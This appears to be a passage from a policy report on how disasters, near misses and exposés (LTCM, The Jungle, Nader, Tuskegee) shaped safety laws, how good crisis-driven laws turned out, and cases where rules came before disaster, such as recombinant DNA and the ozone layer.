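Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) was an American hedge fund whose partners included two winners of the Nobel prize in economics. At the start of 1998 it had almost $5 billion of its own capital and had borrowed about $25 for every dollar of it. After Russia defaulted on its debt that August, the fund's bets lost money at the same time. It lost $4.6 billion in under four months.

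The Federal Reserve Bank of New York feared that a sudden collapse would force many other firms to sell at once. On September 23 it brought the fund's main creditors together, and 14 firms put in about $3.6 billion to wind the fund down slowly. They used no public money, and the wider financial system survived.

In May 1998, four months before the rescue of LTCM, Brooksley Born, who chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, asked whether privately traded derivatives, which LTCM used heavily, needed more oversight. In October, a month after the rescue, Congress temporarily barred her agency from making new rules on them. A government working group recommended in 1999 that hedge funds disclose more about their risks, but Congress did not require it, and in December 2000 it exempted most of these derivatives from regulation. Most large hedge fund advisers did not have to register with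 the government until the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which followed the 2008 financial crisis.

Markets were booming in 1998, so the politics already favoured looser rules, as Banner and Dagher would expect. The successful rescue made regulation even easier to oppose. The fund's partners and wealthy investors had lost the most, and opponents could point out that private creditors had solved the problem themselves.

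### Why people read a near miss as proof of safety

Psychologists have found the same reaction in individuals. Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, argue that managers judge a near miss as a success and so feel safer afterwards. In their first study, students, NASA staff and NASA contractors rated the manager of a space mission that ended in success, a near miss or failure. They rated the near-miss manager about as highly as the successful one, and both well above the one whose mission failed, even though the near-miss mission had avoided failure partly by luck.

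In their second experiment, Dillon and Tinsley had students run a simulated Mars rover day by day, for a payoff that depended on their choices. Driving in bad conditions could wreck the rover's wheels. All the students saw the same data on how often the wheels failed, but one of the two groups also read a paragraph about earlier near misses. The danger felt smaller to that group, and they chose the riskier option more often.

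A simulated rover is very different from a real reactor because nobody dies if it breaks. But a later study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin, quoted in Schneier on Security's *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making* (2015), similarly found that people who interpret a near miss as a disaster that did not occur underestimate the next danger and take more risk.

This reaction is not always a mistake. Sandman (2014), in *Interpreting Near Misses*, explains that whether it is one depends on whether people already know how often a near miss turns into an accident. His example is a tank that almost explodes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a safety manager knows one such incident in 50 ends in an explosion. More near misses are then bad news, because ten incidents a year mean an 18 percent chance of at least one explosion and 20 mean a 33 percent chance.

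A worker who has no idea of the ratio can reasonably learn the opposite from the same events. If every ratio from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first, the estimated chance that the next incident ends in an explosion is

1 ÷ (n + 2)

after n incidents that ended harmlessly. It starts at one half, and falls to 8 percent after ten incidents and about 1 percent after a hundred. The worker becomes more confident with every near miss, as the estimate says he should. The rover experiment removed this excuse, because the students had the failure data.

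The way a near miss is presented has some effect on how people respond. Sandman describes research that distinguished "resilient" near misses, in which people seem to have prevented the accident by skill, from "vulnerable" ones, in which luck prevented it. Stories of the first kind led people to take fewer precautions, while people who heard stories that stressed luck took about as many as if they had heard nothing.

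That is discouraging for anyone who hopes a near miss will alarm the public, and it helps explain why the Browns Ferry fire led to rules while LTCM's near-collapse did not. The NRC had engineers who could see how the fire might have ended, and it could write a rule without persuading voters or Congress. Reform after LTCM required persuading legislators, who had heard the episode described as a sign of resilience.

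Tinsley writes that many, if not most, man-made disasters follow near misses. Sandman cautions that after a tank explodes, investigators search its records and almost always find a precursor, but nobody searches the records of tanks that never exploded. A regulator that treated every near miss as a warning would therefore respond to many that meant little.

### *The Jungle* and the two laws of 1906

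Upton Sinclair's novel *The Jungle*, about immigrant workers in Chicago's meatpacking plants, came out as a book in February 1906, a year after a socialist newspaper serialised it. By then, Congress had considered more than 100 food and drug bills over 25 years without passing a general law. Government chemists had been testing preservatives on volunteers since 1902, and magazines had exposed worthless medicines. Federal inspectors had examined some meat since the 1890s, mainly to satisfy foreign buyers.

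Americans already had good reason to doubt their food before Sinclair wrote. He gave them a vivid picture of rats, filth and spoiled meat going into products they ate. President Theodore Roosevelt distrusted Sinclair's politics and sent two investigators, Charles Neill and James Reynolds, to check the claims. They found conditions dirty enough to make their report embarrassing, though they did not confirm every claim. Roosevelt sent part of it to Congress in June, while a House committee was weakening the meat inspection bill. He signed both the Meat Inspection Act and the Pure Food and Drug Act on June 30, four months after the book appeared.

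The meat law required federal inspection throughout slaughter and processing, which addressed the dirt that had disgusted readers. It did nothing about the injuries, low pay and exhausting work that Sinclair had mainly wanted to expose, and he complained that the public had reacted to the state of its food rather than to the workers' suffering.

The meat companies also shaped the law. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* explains that the largest packers first opposed inspection, then supported it as a way to win back customers, as long as taxpayers paid for it. Smaller competitors found the new requirements harder to meet. This is close to what Stigler's theory predicts, although the packers would have preferred no scandal and no law.

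The book's connection to the food and drug law is weaker. The Senate had passed that bill five days before the date usually given for the book's publication, and *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* claims only that the novel "eased the path". In 1911 the Supreme Court held that the law did not forbid false claims that a medicine could cure a disease.

### Ralph Nader and car safety

About 47,000 people died on American roads in 1965, and the country's millionth road death had come in 1951. Researchers had known for years that much of the harm came from what happened inside the car, when a driver struck the steering column or flew through the windscreen. Ford had sold seat belts and padded dashboards as options in the 1950s. But car makers and most officials blamed drivers, and federal rules covered little beyond brake fluid, seat belts and cars that the government bought.

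*Unsafe at Any Speed*, by the young lawyer Ralph Nader, published in November 1965, shifted the blame to the manufacturers, accusing them of knowing how to build safer cars and choosing not to. Its first chapter attacked the way General Motors' Chevrolet Corvair handled on the road. A Senate subcommittee under Abraham Ribicoff, which Nader was advising, had begun hearings on car safety before the book came out.

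General Motors then hired private detectives, who followed Nader and questioned his friends about his politics and sex life. After reporters found out, the company's president, James Roche, apologised to Nader in March 1966 at a televised hearing of Ribicoff's subcommittee. Road deaths were too familiar to be news, but a giant company spying on its critic was a new story with an obvious villain. The book sold far better afterwards, and the car makers were much less able to resist a strong bill.

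President Johnson, who had already proposed a law, signed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act in September 1966, nine months after the book appeared. No member of either chamber had voted against it. The first general standards applied to cars built from January 1968 and included requirements for seat belts, brakes and steering columns that collapse in a crash. Of the three exposés, this one led to the law that best matched the harm it described.

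The scandal's effect did not depend on Nader being right about the Corvair. In 1972 a federal study found that the early models handled no worse than comparable cars of the time. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* says only that Nader's work "purportedly led to" the new rules. Congress would probably have passed a law without the scandal, since hearings had begun and the president wanted one. The scandal seems to have made the law stricter, much as the elixir deaths strengthened the drug bill of 1938.

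### The Tuskegee revelations

In 1932 the US Public Health Service began following about 400 Black men with syphilis and about 200 without it in Macon County, Alabama, to study the effects of leaving the disease untreated. The doctors told the men they were being treated for "bad blood". When penicillin became the standard cure in the 1940s, the researchers withheld it. At least 28 men, and perhaps more than 100, died of syphilis or its complications.

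The study was never secret within medicine. Its researchers published about a dozen papers, the first in 1936, and many doctors read them without objecting. In 1966 Peter Buxtun, who worked for the Public Health Service, complained that the study was unethical, and in 1969 a panel of doctors reviewed it and decided it should continue. Buxtun eventually took his evidence to the Associated Press, and the general public learned of the study when it published Jean Heller's story on July 25, 1972. The government ended the study that autumn.

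Congress held hearings in 1973, the same year that the sterilisation of two Black girls in Alabama caused another scandal. President Nixon signed the National Research Act in July 1974, two years after the story. The act created a commission to set out ethical principles for research on people, and required institutions that applied for federal health research grants to have a board review such research. The health service had required a form of committee review for its own grants since 1966, so the act strengthened an existing system.

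The law addressed the main wrong, which was using people in research without their informed consent. But its review board requirement applied to outside institutions seeking grants, whereas government doctors had run the Tuskegee study themselves. The requirement also left out much privately funded research.

### How the two routes compare

In this table, "disaster" in the four case types stands for whatever event prompted the measure.

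| Measure | Already in place or pending | Trigger and deaths | Reform lag | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear fire rules, 1980 (US) | General fire requirement from 1971 | Browns Ferry, 1975: none | 5 years 11 months | Strengthened an existing regime |
| National Environmental Policy Act, 1970 (US) | Bill that stalled in 1968 | Santa Barbara, 1969: none | 11 months | Released a pending measure |
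| Hotline, 1963 | Ordinary diplomatic channels | Missile crisis, 1962: one pilot shot down | 10 months | Created the regime |
| Test ban treaty, 1963 | Talks since 1958 | Missile crisis | Almost 1 year | Released a pending measure |
| Hedge fund disclosure (US) | Little federal oversight | LTCM, 1998: none | None | No reform |
| Meat Inspection Act, 1906 (US) | Limited inspection | *The Jungle*: unknown | 4 months to signature | Strengthened an existing regime |
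| Pure Food and Drug Act, 1906 (US) | Bill already through the Senate | *The Jungle* and earlier reporting: unknown | 10 months | Released a pending measure |
| Vehicle safety act, 1966 (US) | A few narrow federal standards | *Unsafe at Any Speed*: about 47,000 a year | 9 months to signature; 2 years to first general standards | Created the regime |
| National Research Act, 1974 (US) | Review policy for federal grants | Tuskegee, 1972: at least 28 | 2 years to signature | Strengthened an existing regime |

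Reform can happen without a new mass-death disaster, sometimes quickly. The table lists famous laws, so it cannot show how often this happens. A fairer sample would include the near misses that the FAA had on record but did not act on before the Potomac collision. It would also include exposés such as a 1966 article in which the Harvard doctor Henry Beecher described 22 unethical medical studies. The article influenced policy on research grants, but Congress passed no law in response.

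Beecher's exposé may have failed to produce a law partly because it left out the researchers' names. The exposés that led to laws gave the public somebody to blame: the meatpackers, General Motors, the Public Health Service. After the Santa Barbara oil spill, the public could blame the Interior Department. Blame mattered less after the Browns Ferry fire because the NRC already had the authority to act. LTCM's partners were easy to blame for recklessness, but they had mostly lost their own money and that of rich clients, so few voters were angry about the losses.

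A single photograph of an oil-covered bird could show people what had gone wrong at Santa Barbara. This fits Birkland's finding that visible damage affects politics more than intangible danger does. An exposé has to make visible a harm that is spread over years. Sinclair did this with a novel, and Heller did it by reporting that the government had watched men go untreated. Nader's statistics drew less attention than the detectives who tailed him. In both Sinclair's case and Nader's, a powerful institution then gave a second, more official account, through Roosevelt's investigators and Roche's apology.

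Publication also makes a slow harm resemble a focusing event in one way, because policymakers and the public learn of it at the same time. Black lung never had its own moment when both groups learned of it at once.

### Whether an exposé can replace a disaster

An exposé can trigger reform without a sudden catastrophe, but the harm it reveals may have been killing people for years. By the time Nader's book appeared, cars had killed well over a million Americans, far more than all the mine explosions, air crashes and poisoned medicines that led to American safety laws. When the Tuskegee study was exposed, the men in it had waited 40 years, including more than 20 years after doctors had a cure. Nobody knows how many people bad meat had killed by 1906. Car safety and Tuskegee are therefore cases of rules that followed deaths, and *The Jungle* probably is too.

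Browns Ferry passes the test much more clearly, because the fire exposed a fault in how engineers laid out safety cables before that fault had killed anyone. Santa Barbara passes if the test counts only human deaths, but not if it also counts harm to wildlife. The missile crisis passes if the test concerns nuclear war between two armed powers, but the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had already shown what the weapons did.

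An exposé could also count as a route to reform without mass deaths if it revealed a hazard instead of a death toll, as scientists' report of the ozone hole largely did. A year before the Browns Ferry fire, inspectors' notes on the plant's cables could have provided material for such an exposé. But a reporter who published them would have had no victims to describe, and the plant's owner could have replied that it had never had a serious fire.

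## How good the laws made after disasters are

A law that follows a disaster or a scandal can still be a bad law. Critics of crisis-driven laws make three separate charges:

- Haste: lawmakers acted before anyone knew what had caused the disaster.
- Overreach: the law costs more than the harm it prevents.
- Misdirection: lawmakers guarded against a repeat of the last accident, or against something that had not caused it.

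A law can deserve one of these criticisms without deserving the others. Congress took eighteen months after a 2009 airline crash to pass a law on pilot experience, so the law was hardly rushed, but both pilots in the crash already met its best-known requirement.

### Why alarm can lead to the wrong rule

People judge how likely an event is partly by how easily they can think of an example, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, describe how this habit can spread a false belief through a society. A striking event starts people talking about a danger. Others who know little about it adopt the belief because so many people seem to hold it, and some doubters keep quiet to avoid disapproval. The more people talk, the more easily everyone can recall the danger, and the more likely it seems. Kuran and Sunstein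 call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

A simple model shows how sensible people can end up wrong together. Suppose people say in turn whether a product is dangerous, and each has a private clue that is right two times in three. Each weighs that clue equally with what earlier speakers seem to have known, and relies on it if the evidence is evenly balanced. If the first two speakers agree, the third should go along with them whatever the third clue suggests, and so should everyone after. If the first two disagree, they cancel out and the process starts again. The first pair to agree is wrong with probability

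(1/3)² ÷ [(1/3)² + (2/3)²] = 1/5.

A vote among a hundred people who each relied on their own clue would be wrong less than one time in a thousand.

In the same model, the crowd is right four times in five, so a cascade does not prove that a danger is imaginary. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often help by drawing attention to long-neglected problems. Their examples of harmful cascades include the alarm over Alar, a chemical that growers sprayed on apples.

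In *Economic analysis, risk regulation, and the dynamics of policy regret* (2017), the environmental economist Lori Bennear describes a related reaction that she calls policy regret. This is the feeling after a crisis that officials should have seen the risk and did too little about it, and it tends to come with a strong urge to reform. After Hurricane Katrina, for example, investigators found that engineers had designed the levees for "standard" hurricanes rather than the most severe storms.

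After a disaster, people may regret a decision that was reasonable when it was made. Suppose a disaster would cost $10 billion and has a 1 in 500 chance of happening each year. The expected loss is $20 million a year, so an official who refuses to spend $50 million a year to prevent it has made a reasonable choice, even if the disaster then happens. If the true chance was 1 in 100, the expected loss was $100 million a year and the refusal was an error. The public will be equally angry in both cases. The disaster is five times as likely under the second estimate, so its occurrence is some evidence that officials had underestimated the risk, but not proof.

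### New medicines after 1962

The most influential charge of overreach is against the American drug amendments of 1962, which required companies to prove that a new medicine worked. In 1973 the economist Sam Peltzman used the growth of the drug market to predict that, without the law, companies would have introduced about 40 new medicines a year, close to the average before 1962. They actually introduced about 16. He also found little evidence that ineffective drugs had been a large share of sales before the law. He concluded that consumers had lost about as much as they would from a 5 to 10 percent tax on medicines.

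Critics pointed out that the number of new medicines had begun to fall before 1962, and that it also fell in countries without the American law. A count of new medicines also gives a minor variation the same weight as a breakthrough. In 1978 Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that during the 1960s the number of new medicines per dollar of research fell about sixfold in the United States and about threefold in Britain. The American law could therefore account for a further halving, which is a large effect but much less than the whole decline.

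The requirement that Peltzman blamed came from long hearings on drug prices, not from the thalidomide disaster, so critics could call it misdirected but not hasty.

### The Sarbanes-Oxley Act

Roberta Romano, whose statistical study found that banking laws passed in crises are longer and more restrictive, had earlier attacked the Sarbanes-Oxley Act on all three grounds. Romano (2005), *The Sarbanes-Oxley Act and the Making of Quack Corporate Governance*, examined four of the act's requirements. The act required companies to put independent directors on their audit committees, stopped auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit, banned company loans to executives and made executives certify the company's accounts.

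The House passed a bill in April 2002, four months after its first hearing on the collapse of Enron. The Senate acted in July, when elections were approaching and the telecommunications company WorldCom had also collapsed in an accounting scandal. Both chambers had planned only to make companies disclose loans to executives, but the Senate changed this to a ban through an amendment that nobody debated. Reformers had promoted several of the ideas for years, and Romano argues that those ideas had little to do with why Enron failed. She adds that Congress ignored existing research suggesting the four requirements would not work.

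Her criticism does not cover the act's main new institution, a board to inspect and discipline auditors. Auditors had previously policed themselves, so the board directly addressed what had gone wrong. In *Criticizing the Critics*, Brown (2006) conceded that the act was unevenly drafted, but thought that it had improved how companies are run and that scholars attacked it largely because it contradicted their theories.

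*SOX after Ten Years* (Coates and Srinivasan, 2014) reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that nobody could yet say whether the Sarbanes-Oxley Act had done more good than harm. The costs are easier to measure. The act's most expensive section requires auditors to check a company's internal controls (its procedures for preventing fraud and error). Large companies spent an average of $5.9 million each to comply with that section in the first year. Their spending fell by 15 to 40 percent in the second year, and surveys show that it fell by about another quarter after the audit oversight board relaxed its standard in 2007.

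Accounting improved after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. In 2005 auditors found serious weaknesses in the controls of 16.9 percent of the companies they checked, and by 2010 the figure was 2.4 percent. But the act covered almost every large listed company at once, so researchers had no similar group to compare them with. Investors frightened by Enron might have demanded better accounts without the act.

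The same difficulty weakens some of the criticisms of the act. Early studies found that American companies invested less after 2002 than British and Canadian ones. Later researchers compared small companies just above and below $75 million, the size at which the controls section applied, and found that both groups had cut investment. The decline had begun by 1999. Coates told Congress in *Reassessing Sarbanes-Oxley* (2025) that compliance costs had risen no faster than inflation since the board's changes. He has long defended the act, but his view of its costs is consistent with the earlier review.

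### A rule that the crash pilots already met

On February 12, 2009, a Colgan Air turboprop crashed near Buffalo, New York, killing all 49 people on board and one on the ground. When the stall warning went off, the captain pulled the nose up instead of pushing it down, as he should have, and made the stall worse. He had only 109 hours in that type of aircraft, according to the FAA's *Bombardier DHC-8-400*, and investigators found that the pilots had broken a rule against distractions in the cockpit.

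In August 2010 Congress required that airline first officers, the second pilots, normally have 1,500 hours of flying experience. Regional airlines had commonly hired pilots with as few as 250. The captain of the Colgan flight had 3,379 hours and the first officer had 2,244, so the rule would not have kept either out of the cockpit. Congress took the requirement from the licence that captains already needed. The rule took effect in August 2013, four and a half years after the crash. This report classifies it as strengthening an existing regime.

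*Counting the Hours* (Werfelman, 2010) reported that William Voss, president of the Flight Safety Foundation, an independent research and advocacy group, said he was not sure the rule would have the intended effect. Government auditors later found no direct relationship between accidents and total flight hours, but pilots with more time in the particular type of aircraft had fewer accidents, which suggests a different rule from the one Congress passed. The final version did allow some credit for training. According to the Flight Safety Foundation, military pilots need 750 hours and graduates of approved university courses need 1,000.

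The pilots' union, ALPA (2026), whose members benefit when qualified pilots are scarce, credits the 1,500-hour rule with transforming airline safety. No American airliner had a crash as deadly as Colgan's until the Potomac collision in 2025, but the 2010 law also led to new rules on fatigue, stall training and pilots' records, which match the causes of the Colgan crash much better. The aviation news site The Air Current suggests that more experienced pilots may find it easier to resist commercial pressure. That indirect benefit is plausible, but the rule is still the clearest example of misdirection among these laws.

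### Germany's reactor closures

Germany's government closed eight reactors within months of the Fukushima accident. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated the cost of those closures and two later ones through the end of 2017. They trained a machine-learning model on hourly data to predict how much electricity each power plant would have produced if the reactors had kept running. By their estimate, coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power.

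A study of Germany's nuclear phaseout put its cost at about $12 billion a year, with more than 70 percent of it from deaths due to air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports the study's estimates of 1,100 extra deaths and $8.7 billion in pollution costs a year, or about $7.9 million per death. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) reports that a revised version of the study, with data to 2019, estimated health costs of €3–8 billion a year.

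The closures also reduced the risk of an accident, but probably not by enough to justify their cost. Suppose a major German accident would cost $500 billion. At $12 billion a year, closing ten reactors would break even only if it prevented one such accident about every 42 years, or every 420 reactor-years (years of operation by a single reactor). The world's power reactors have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, and accidents at two plants, Chernobyl and Fukushima, have contaminated large areas, a rate of about one per 10,000 reactor-years. If the closures cost €3 billion a year and an accident €500 billion, the break-even rate would be one accident per 1,670 or so reactor-years, still about six times the historical rate.

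Germany's 2002 law would have closed some of these reactors at about the same time anyway, so only part of the cost is due to Fukushima. In a 2015 survey, 81 percent of Germans supported the phase-out. Jarvis and his co-authors suggest that people overestimate the danger of a nuclear accident and notice air pollution less. In *Fear of Democracy* (2006), Kahan, Slovic and colleagues object to treating such views only as errors, since people also disagree about risk because they have different values. Those differences are a fair reason to let voters decide, but voters need to know about the 1,100 deaths first.

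### The defence of legislating in a crisis

The law professor John Coffee argues in *The Political Economy of Dodd-Frank* (2012) that the alternative to a flawed crisis law is usually no law. Investors, he says, are scattered and each has too little at stake to organise, while financial firms are few, rich and well organised, so in ordinary times the firms get their way. A crisis gives ambitious politicians a reason to organise the investors' side, and a reform passes. Then attention fades, regulators implement the law half-heartedly, and Congress starts to weaken it. Coffee calls this cycle the "Regulatory Sine Curve".

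He accepts that crisis laws contain mistakes but says the later part of the cycle usually removes them quickly. Romano expects bad laws to stay because repeal is so difficult. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act partly supports both views. The statute was almost intact after ten years, as Romano would expect, but regulators and Congress had relaxed its most expensive requirement and exempted the smallest companies. The cycle may also remove rules that were not mistakes. Bank capital rules have weakened since Dodd-Frank too, and Giannetti (2026) describes further relief for American banks while Switzerland proposes to make its largest bank hold more capital.

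Coffee's claim describes American coal mining well, but it is too strong if it means that reform never happens without a crisis, because some banking laws were passed in ordinary times.

Mining also provides the best evidence that a crisis law can save lives. A study summarised in the Cry Wolf Project's *Mine Safety* found that the death rate among underground coal miners did not decline between 1950 and 1969, then fell significantly between 1970 and 1980, after the act that followed the Farmington explosion. The number of deaths has been falling since 1925, but that is compatible with a death rate that didn't decline before the act, because an industry that employs fewer miners will have fewer deaths even if each job is just as dangerous. The project collects examples of industry warnings about regulation that proved wrong, so it had a reason to choose this study. The study also has no comparison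 group, but a change in the death rate just after a much stricter law is hard to dismiss.

### Whether earlier drafting produced better laws

The cases with some evidence of the laws' effects do not show that laws drafted before a disaster work better than those written afterwards. We would expect the laws drafted earlier to work better if haste were the main problem.

| Law | Drafted before the disaster? | Charge with most support | Evidence of effect |
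|---|---|---|---|
| New-drug section, 1938 (US) | No | None | Kept thalidomide off the American market |
| Drug amendments, 1962 (US) | Mostly | Overreach and misdirection | Fewer new medicines, though the law caused only part of the fall |
| Coal Mine Health and Safety Act, 1969 (US) | Yes | None | Death rate fell after two decades without a decline |
| Sarbanes-Oxley Act, 2002 (US) | Some of its ideas | Haste | Better accounts; net benefit unknown |
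| Pilot-hours rule, 2010 (US) | No, but borrowed from captains' licences | Misdirection | No clear link between total hours and accidents |
| Reactor closures, 2011 (Germany) | Yes, in a 2002 law | Overreach | Health costs of €3–8 billion a year |

The mining act has the best record in the table and the German closures have the worst, though both were largely ready before the disasters. The new-drug section of 1938, drafted only after the elixir deaths, also did well. In these cases, a law's success depended more on whether it addressed what had gone wrong than on when it was drafted, but six cases that people already argue about cannot support a general rule.

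Having a bill already drafted can make legislators more likely to pass a law that addresses the wrong problem. In *Further Assessment of the Iron Law of Financial Regulation*, Romano criticises the "off-the-rack solutions" that legislators adopt when they feel they must act quickly. Proposals to keep AI legislation "on the shelf" carry the same risk, because the accident that occurs may not be the kind the bill was written to address.

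### Investigation, expiry dates and review

One remedy is to investigate before legislating, though the Colgan case shows that this may not be enough. Investigators issued their report, with 25 recommendations, in February 2010, according to Aero Corner's *Colgan Air Flight 3407*, and Congress still passed the hours rule six months later. Public attention also fades during the wait, as it did after the East Palestine derailment.

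A good investigation doesn't guarantee action either. *Families of the 67 who died in last year's midair collision* (Funk, 2026) reports that by September 2026 the NTSB was dissatisfied with the FAA's response to a third of its 33 recommendations on the Potomac collision. *Regulating in the Light* (Taub, 2014) proposes public hearings after a crisis to keep politicians working on reform. Such hearings would suit a two-stage approach, in which Congress quickly gives a regulator authority to act and leaves the detailed standards until investigators report.

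Romano also recommends expiry dates and experiments in financial laws. An expiry date, or sunset clause, ends a law unless the legislature renews it, so lawmakers must reconsider it when they are calmer. The evidence from security laws is discouraging. After the September 11 attacks, Congress put an expiry date on 16 surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act, then made 14 of them permanent in 2006. A programme to protect chemical plants from terrorists expired in July 2023 because Congress failed to agree on a renewal. So an expiry date may leave a questionable power in place and end a useful safeguard. If Coffee is right, an expiry date would also give industry a second chance to defeat a law after the public has stopped paying attention.

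Scheduled review is less drastic, because the law stays in force while officials study it. Romano favours regular, comprehensive reassessment for this reason. European governments revised their chemical accident rules this way. The American auditor board's 2007 changes are the best evidence that revision can cut costs. In a government survey, most companies that responded said the changes had saved them money, often 25 percent or more a year. Congress had not scheduled that revision, but it had given the board the power to make it.

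Review works only if officials can tell what a law has done. Benefit-cost analysis helps, and federal agencies have had to do it for expensive regulations since 1981, but Congress does not have to when it writes a figure such as 1,500 hours into a statute. Introducing a rule in stages would give researchers a comparison group. The size threshold in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act accidentally provided one, which is how researchers learned that small companies exempt from the section on internal controls had also cut their investment.

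## When safety rules came before disaster

Governments have sometimes made safety rules before a disaster, as they did with the 1926 Air Commerce Act and early nuclear licensing. Other examples come from genetics, the ozone layer, embryo research and the law of war. Lawmakers who act this early have to trust a prediction because they have no disaster to investigate, and the people they want to regulate can object that nothing has happened yet.

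### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join genes from different species, producing recombinant DNA. In June 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course about her plan to put genes from SV40, a virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, telephoned Berg to object. Berg at first saw no real danger, according to *Asilomar, Gene Cloning’s Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025), but he postponed the experiment after asking other scientists.

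In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other linked DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself. Many scientists protested, but all of them complied, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*.

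About 150 people, most of them molecular biologists, met at Asilomar, California, in February 1975 to decide how to resume recombinant DNA research. *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* (Fredrickson, 1991) describes an evening session at which lawyers explained who might be liable for an accident and suggested that the secretary of labor could end up making the rules. This made the scientists more determined to agree on their own rules. The next day, only four or five people voted against the final statement, including James Watson, who had signed the call for a moratorium. The organisers had kept human genetic engineering and biological weapons off the agenda, which made agreement easier but has drawn criticism ever since.

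The National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded most of this research in the United States, adopted the statement as interim rules the day after the meeting and issued full guidelines in June 1976. These banned some experiments and gave every other one two levels of containment:

- Physical containment ran from P1 to P4. P1 meant ordinary good practice, P2 added a few precautions, and P3 required lower air pressure inside the laboratory so that air flowed inwards. P4 required measures such as airlocks, protective clothing and a shower on leaving.
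- Biological containment ran from EK1 to EK3. EK1 meant using a standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, called K-12, that is unlikely to colonise the gut. EK2 required a strain so weakened that about one bacterium in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required feeding tests on animals to confirm that it was safe.

If someone spilled 10 billion EK2 bacteria, about 100 would survive.

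Congress never turned these rules into law. Members introduced bills in 1977 that ranged from licensing laboratories to halting the research, but none reached the floor of either chamber, according to *The NIH Recombinant DNA Guidelines* (Johnson, 1982). The guidelines bound only researchers with federal money, though most companies followed them voluntarily. The NIH could enforce them by withholding grants, and did so after Martin Cline of UCLA tried in 1980 to treat two patients with recombinant DNA without permission.

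Compliance was weaker where the NIH was not monitoring the work. In early 1977, scientists at the University of California, San Francisco, who were racing to clone the gene for insulin, used a DNA carrier that the NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that they kept working with the results for weeks after discovering the breach, and later destroyed them.

The NIH began relaxing the guidelines at the end of 1978. In January 1980 it lowered the requirements for many experiments with K-12, the strain used in about 80 percent of studies, and in July 1981 it exempted most K-12 work from the guidelines. Two scientists, one of them an organiser of Asilomar, had proposed making the rules voluntary in April 1981. The NIH's advisory committee instead voted 17 to 3 in 1982 for a version that kept them mandatory for institutions with NIH funding.

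### The ozone layer

The Montreal Protocol was only partly a precaution, because the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) it restricts were already destroying ozone. According to *The emergence of human influence on the ozone layer by the 1960s*, instruments as good as today's satellites could have detected human damage by the late 1950s. The American ban on CFCs in aerosol sprays is a better example of acting early. It came in 1978, four years after two chemists proposed that the gases could destroy ozone and before anyone had measured a loss. Spray makers could switch cheaply to pumps and other gases.

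Public interest then faded. In 1982 the National Academy of Sciences forecast that steady production of the two main CFCs would eventually reduce ozone by 5 to 7 percent, according to *(R)Evolution of Refrigerants*. Governments had decided in 1981 to draft a treaty, but the Vienna Convention of March 1985 set no limits on production, as IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* explains. Two months later British scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica.

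Governments signed the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 without knowing that CFCs had caused the ozone hole. The proof came the following March, according to the American negotiator Richard Benedick. Governments were therefore responding to visible damage, but they acted before its cause was proven and before most of the cancers the treaty was meant to prevent could occur.

Work on CFC substitutes began before the ozone hole was discovered. Dialogue Earth reports that DuPont, which had a quarter of the world CFC market, identified a replacement in 1976 and patented a way to make it in 1980. But the company did not call for international limits until 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, attribute the change largely to profit. CFCs were earning less, the new chemicals promised more, and American law might have restricted CFCs anyway. An international rule would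 also stop foreign rivals from undercutting the new chemicals with cheaper CFCs.

The original Montreal Protocol of 1987 required industrial countries only to halve their use of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Falkner (2005) calls this agreement partial and says that later revisions, in which business played a key role, made it effective.

### Embryos and the 14-day limit

British doctors delivered the first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation in July 1978. Four years later the government asked a committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock what the law should allow. In 1984 the committee recommended a licensing authority and a ban on keeping any human embryo in a laboratory for more than 14 days. At about that point a line of cells called the primitive streak appears, marking where the body will form, and soon afterwards the embryo can no longer split into twins.

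In February 1985 members of Parliament voted 238 to 66 for Enoch Powell's bill to ban all embryo research. The bill ran out of time, but it gave researchers a strong reason to want regulation. That year two medical bodies set up a voluntary licensing authority, and scientists began campaigning for a law along the lines Warnock had proposed. Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act in November 1990, and the authority created by the Act began licensing in August 1991. Anyone who breaks the 14-day limit can go to prison for up to ten years.

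The limit hardly restricted researchers, because nobody could yet keep an embryo alive in a laboratory for that long. Scientists first came close in 2016 and stopped at day 13. The Act differs from the other cases because its supporters and opponents disagreed about what was morally wrong, a disagreement no accident could have settled.

### Lasers designed to blind

During the 1980s, several armed forces worked on lasers that could permanently blind enemy soldiers. Sweden and Switzerland proposed a ban, and the International Committee of the Red Cross held meetings of experts from 1989 to 1991. People could easily picture the injuries, since poison gas had blinded soldiers in the First World War. The United States resisted the ban until the Pentagon changed its policy in September 1995. The Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser soon afterwards.

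Governments adopted the ban that October as a protocol to a 1980 treaty on inhumane weapons, and it took effect in July 1998. It forbids countries to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, which it defines as sight worse than 20/200 with both eyes. It does not forbid countries to develop such weapons, or soldiers to use lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, even if those lasers sometimes blind people by accident.

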